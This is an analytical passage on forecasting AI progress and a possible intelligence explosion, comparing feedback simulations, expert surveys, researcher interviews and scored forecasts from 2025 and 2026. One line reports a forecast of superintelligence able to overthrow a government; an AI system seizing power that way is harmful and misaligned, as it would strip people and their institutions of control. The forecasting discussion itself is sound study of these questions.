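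These models replace the assumption that the pace of progress will stay the same with an assumption about how it will change. They still extrapolate, but they extrapolate the acceleration, for which there are even fewer data points. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and some milestone was ten years away at the old pace. There are at least four ways progress could continue that are compatible with the one doubling of pace that METR observed.

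| What the pace does next | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 5.0 years |
| Rises by one old pace each year (2, 3, 4) | 2.9 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.2 years |
| Doubles with every two old years' worth of progress | 1.4 years |

The last row is a version of Yudkowsky's chip series. Its pace becomes infinite after 1.44 years, so a milestone thirty years away at the old pace would arrive only about two weeks later than one ten years away. The first row treats the speed-up as a single jump. Choosing between these two rows requires knowing whether the next gain in ability will help research as much as the last one did, which the acceleration condition was meant to answer.

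Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads Cotra's use of "naively" as an acknowledgment that the calculation is oversimplified, and the word is apt. AI's contribution already has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and it would have to grow even faster for progress to compound. The doubling at Anthropic makes that faster growth more believable than it was a year ago, but the doubling is a single, very uncertain observation.

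### How much to trust a simulation

A simulation has the advantage over a curve of making its assumptions visible, but those assumptions can still be wrong. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses, taken from other timelines models and from asking around, so the match between his 2032 estimate and Lifland's December median of early 2032 is weak evidence for either. Kokotajlo's remark in August that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date calls for the same caution, because one person had chosen the numbers for all three. The August update also acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

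Testing these models against past data doesn't help much. Kwa wanted to run his model on earlier data, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that the test would cover almost none of what the model describes. A simulation of feedback could fit ten years of history perfectly at nearly any feedback strength. Adding equations for the feedback doesn't solve this problem, which statistical methods also have with a trend break that hasn't happened yet.

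More detail also creates more places for mistakes. Until August the AI Futures Model assumed that new algorithms improved AI at once, with no time needed to train a model that used them. Adding the training time made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower. The model still omits AI's effect on chip design and production. Lifland adjusts his forecast by hand for such problems. In December he moved his median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. (The April update gives the starting point as early 2032.) These corrections are sensible, but they make the published forecast partly a judgment about how wrong the simulation is.

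Both models are also sensitive to a few numbers that nobody has measured well. In Kwa's, the dates depend mostly on $\beta$ and $v$. Even so, he gets a date after 2036 only if ideas quickly become harder to find and automation also increases slowly as AI improves. This result is more useful than the median because skeptics can see what they need to argue for and researchers can see what to measure. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time, giving older models the work that people now hand to newer ones, and counting what gets automated each year. Each would narrow the range for $v$, which more time-horizon measurements alone could not do.

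A simulation's failed predictions can also be informative. The August forecasts included a prediction of how much of Anthropic's progress in November would come from AI, which METR's time-horizon curve did not. Within three months, that prediction looked badly wrong. The forecasters then had a specific error to look for, even if they have not found it yet.

Finally, a simulation can model the effects of events that a curve plotted against the date leaves out. For example, one can run Kwa's equations with the same middle values as before, changing only the growth of compute, which stops at the start of 2029. AI's share of research tasks at the start of 2033 is then about 95% instead of 99%, which leaves people five times as much of the work.

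## Expert forecasts and their record

Lifland adjusts his model's dates by hand because he thinks the equations leave things out. Many other forecasters give a probability without using equations. Some judgment is necessary because forecasters can't determine from past scores how much weight to give a regime that hasn't started yet. People who follow the field can also draw on information that no data series contains, such as what researchers at an AI company do each day.

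Forecasters also need judgment to answer conditional questions, such as "if AI can do a month of research alone by 2027, how fast will progress be a year later?" Suppose two people both give a 10% chance of a large speed-up. One doubts that AI will do research soon. The other expects it to, but thinks a shortage of chips will limit the speed-up. An impressive new model should change the first person's forecast a lot and the second's hardly at all, and only a conditional question would reveal this difference.

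### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) asked questions of this kind in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts, most with a background in AI research, and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests.

METR's main question to participants was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, a threefold acceleration. No single benchmark can compare models so far apart in ability, so METR asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging how economically valuable each model was.

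The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected any speed-up to come mainly from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first and largest stage of training.

METR then asked for the same probability on the assumption that AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. If $R$ is AI doing such research and $S$ is the threefold speed-up, one person's answers should satisfy

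$$P(S) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R) + \big(1-P(R)\big)\,P(S \mid \text{not } R).$$

If the speed-up can't happen without such AI, the last term is zero and $P(R)$ is the first answer divided by the second. That gives 44% for the superforecasters and 98% for the experts. A group's medians don't have to satisfy the formula, and the experts may instead have thought that month-long projects reveal little. But the simplest reading is that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would be able to do the research than about what would follow.

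Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even with such AI, perhaps partly because the deadline is tight. The last two-year period ending before 2029 begins in January 2027. If progress ran at twice the old pace for the first half of 2027, it would have to average 3.3 times the old pace for the next eighteen months. Even someone who expected an intelligence explosion in 2029 should have given a probability close to zero.

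The baseline makes the outcome easier to reach than it sounds, though. Epoch AI later estimated that its capability index had risen 1.85 times as fast since April 2024 as before, and METR's 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is relative to a period that began in March 2024. Multiplying the two suggests that Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026 was already about 3.5 times that of 2022 and 2023. The calculation is crude because both figures have wide error bars and the first covers the whole industry. The pace would also have to last for two years. Even so, the outcome, which the experts gave a one-in-five chance, no longer looks remote.

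RE-Bench, a test with shorter, day-long machine learning tasks, was much less informative because many participants already expected AI to outperform people on it by 2027. Participants learned most from conditions they were unsure about. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained far more doubtful.

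The groups also disagreed about what acceleration would do to society. The experts gave a median probability above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when the groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The written explanations suggest this was partly because the groups imagined different scenarios. The experts generally took the acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on that.

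The survey had eighteen participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. The method is more valuable than the numbers, and a larger survey could use it to find out which test results would change people's minds.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

The pilot study's experts were mainly forecasters. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed people closer to AI research. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

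The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks were. Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles without people.

Researchers disagreed mainly about whether that route is already clear. Those at the leading companies mostly thought that steadily improving present methods would be enough, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. One doctoral student argued that it is very hard to train a model to have paradigm-shifting ideas because nobody can recognize such an idea in advance. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work through an enormous search over the choices that go into building a model.

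Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics pointed out that companies need to impress investors, and one warned that talk of an intelligence explosion can get an academic "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies. These explanations could all be true, so working at a leading company is only modest evidence that someone's forecast is better.

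Sixteen of the 25 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was instead telling good ideas from bad, because AI can produce ideas endlessly.

Field and colleagues report that 20 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The team found some participants by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others through recommendations and its own contacts, and 86% of the people it invited did not take part.

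One participant, a company researcher, also gave a forecast that can now be roughly checked. Asked about milestones, the researcher proposed a 40-hour time horizon and said "Maybe we need another five doublings". At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, five doublings would have taken until the summer of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours by November 2026.

### Two forecasts for 2026

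In a forecast published on 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest measured time horizon to be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The longest at the time of the forecast was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the record would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

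Cotra started from the long-run trend, which pointed to just under 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent, faster trend was real. The table shows how much the choice of trend mattered. Each row starts from a five-hour time horizon at Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 and extends one of METR's doubling times over the roughly 400 days to the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Models and tasks behind it | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
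|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025, old tasks | 19 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, old tasks | 27 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, new tasks | 42 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, new tasks | 113 hours |

METR published the two fastest estimates about two weeks after Cotra's forecast. The 131-day trend was close, since METR put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours in November, though on a different set of tasks. That is Cotra's 80th percentile, which one outcome in five should reach or exceed, so the January forecast was low but its range was reasonable. The March correction may prove less accurate, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at METR's November pace.

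In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at around 1.6. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs chips. With Kokotajlo's settings, takeoff came about two years after that point in the AI Futures Model.

METR's assessment implied that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one by the autumn. Both figures could be right if AI's extra contribution grew from 20% to 70% in about six months, doubling every 3.3 months. In that case, Greenblatt's skepticism about the staff survey was sound, and the mistake would have been to expect slow growth from there.

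### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened since early 2025 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, though only slightly by Todd's account.

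Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month and that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
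| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

In his first two forecasts, Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still greatly underestimated it. His worst miss was in mathematics, where he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, the median date for such a solution was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026.

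Forecasters predicted AI's effect on the wider economy more accurately than its capabilities. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd counts that as correct.

Todd gives a generous assessment of company leaders, saying that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. A threefold error, the upper end of that range, adds only a year to a six-month promise, but it would turn a two-year forecast of automated research into a six-year one.

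### Doubting the trend and trusting it

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a model's score goes from 2% to 4%, its odds of success roughly double, and the same doubling takes a score of 10% to about 18%, not 12%. Low scores that have barely risen can therefore start rising quickly without any change in the underlying trend.

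The second error is clearly a mistake, and Todd says he had corrected both by the end of 2025. The first is harder to fault. Even in December 2025, Epoch AI's test favored a change of trend by only about 5.7 to 1, and forecasters at the start of that year had much less data. When two trends seem about equally likely, splitting the difference is a sensible way to avoid a large error, although the forecast will be somewhat wrong whichever trend continues.

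In these cases, people saw the faster trend and discounted it. In others, the trend itself was wrong. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling from Opus 4.5 would have predicted a time horizon of 19 hours at the end of 2026, which would have been further off than Cotra's forecast. In mathematics, forecasters had no series of solved famous problems to extend.

The AI Futures Project's miss differed from the others because its model already included feedback. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, reported that the team's timelines had hardly changed and that its members felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic that the team had given almost no chance in its forecasts.

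Forecasters who adjusted their predictions from the new trend toward the old one were less accurate in 2025 and 2026 because the new trend lasted. Had growth fallen back to the old rate, as several careful people predicted, the same adjustment would have made their predictions more accurate. The record therefore doesn't show that forecasters should now trust the latest trend completely or assume that it will steepen again.

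### Which forecasts get scored

Todd's result also depends on when he scored the forecasts. Once a model scores 94% in September, a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 is clearly too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until the year is over. Scoring in October therefore catches many underestimates and few overestimates. One of Todd's own forecasts, that revenue at the leading companies would reach $225 billion, may still turn out too high.

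The forecasts were also not independent. Nearly all the capability forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would continue, and when it did, nearly all forecasters erred in the same direction. Their errors are therefore closer to one observation about AI progress than to dozens of observations about forecasters.

Other ways of choosing forecasts give quite different results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, all overestimated how fast AI would progress. Five forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate, and predictions usually have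 to be extreme to become famous.

Choosing which forecasts to grade before anyone knows the outcomes prevents selecting only the successful ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review, does this by ending each edition with about ten predictions and grading all of them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. However, the same team writes and grades the predictions, and a hit rate means little without knowing how bold the predictions were.

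Epoch AI reviewed another complete set of forecasts, from AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. The median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results, except on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI seems to hold much better for 2026, and for forecasts made a year or more ahead, than for one-year forecasts of 2025.

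*AI 2027* overestimated progress in some areas and underestimated it in others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. With the original data, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027.

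But the same scenario greatly underestimated the largest company's revenue, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's speedup of research is now about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Someone could therefore make the scenario look accurate or inaccurate by choosing which results to cite. Of these measures, the speed of research is the most relevant to forecasting research automation, but it has the least data.

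### Where the forecasters stood in late 2026

Expectations had been rising before METR's assessment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, members of the LEAP panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. In November, several well-known forecasters changed their forecasts much more within about two weeks.

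Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the more prominent doubters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

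Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that an AI takeoff would be gradual enough to see coming. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's current position, which is that without any slowdown there is a one in three chance within a year of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. This is consistent with his earlier view, because a gradual change can also be very fast.

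In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20% (10–20% in the conversation itself). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

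| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | One in three |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

The forecasts are for slightly different events, so the rows can't be compared exactly. If Christiano's one-in-three chance also held for a second year, the chance over both years would be 56%, close to Kokotajlo's figure. The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil is also smaller than it sounds. Moving from 20% to 50% requires evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. A single further release could supply about that much evidence in the earlier example of a score whose pace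 of improvement might have doubled.

Erdil's timeline has also shortened. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opens with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median of 2040 is much sooner than that, although "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean quite the same thing.

METR's assessment prompted much of this movement in one direction, so the revised forecasts do not independently confirm one another. The assessment's most informative evidence is also secret. The forecasters also talk to one another. Patel wrote his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and interviewed Christiano the same month. Mowshowitz adds that many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, November's jump reflects forecasters' delay in responding to news at least as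 much as any change in AI research that month.

### The premises behind the disagreement

Erdil identifies the main premise as the software-only singularity, an acceleration that sustains itself through many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. Both of Patel's guests accept that this could happen, but Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to justify a high probability within three years. In terms of the feedback models, he doubts that the return to research stays above one for long enough.

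Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and thinks a large acceleration would then be more likely than not. If, for illustration, he and Erdil both gave a 75% chance to full automation before 2029, Kokotajlo's overall probability of an explosion, more than 50%, would require a chance of more than two in three that one follows automation. Erdil's overall probability of 20% would imply a chance of about 27%. The larger disagreement here is about what happens after automation, whereas the groups in METR's pilot study had seemed to disagree mostly about whether AI would be able to do the research.

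They also differ over the weaknesses of current AI, such as how much data it needs to learn something new. Kokotajlo expects these to "melt away relatively quickly" once research speeds up, because automated researchers would work on them. That is plausible if the remedy is a better algorithm, but faster research would help much less if the remedy requires years of experience in real workplaces.

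In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still thinks that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and that this is why they can't take over most office work. He no longer thinks this lack will keep them from doing AI research, partly because they advanced so quickly in mathematics. Someone could agree with him on this and still reject the forecast if they think, like many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, that choosing a good research idea is the hard part.

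The forecasters' predictions for 2027 would test some of these premises better than others. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much, so success on these tasks would do little to show which of them is right. If one company fully automated its AI research and capabilities then rose no faster than before for six months, that would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's view. Erdil would find it very hard to explain if capabilities instead rose three times as fast over those six months on a fixed stock of chips.
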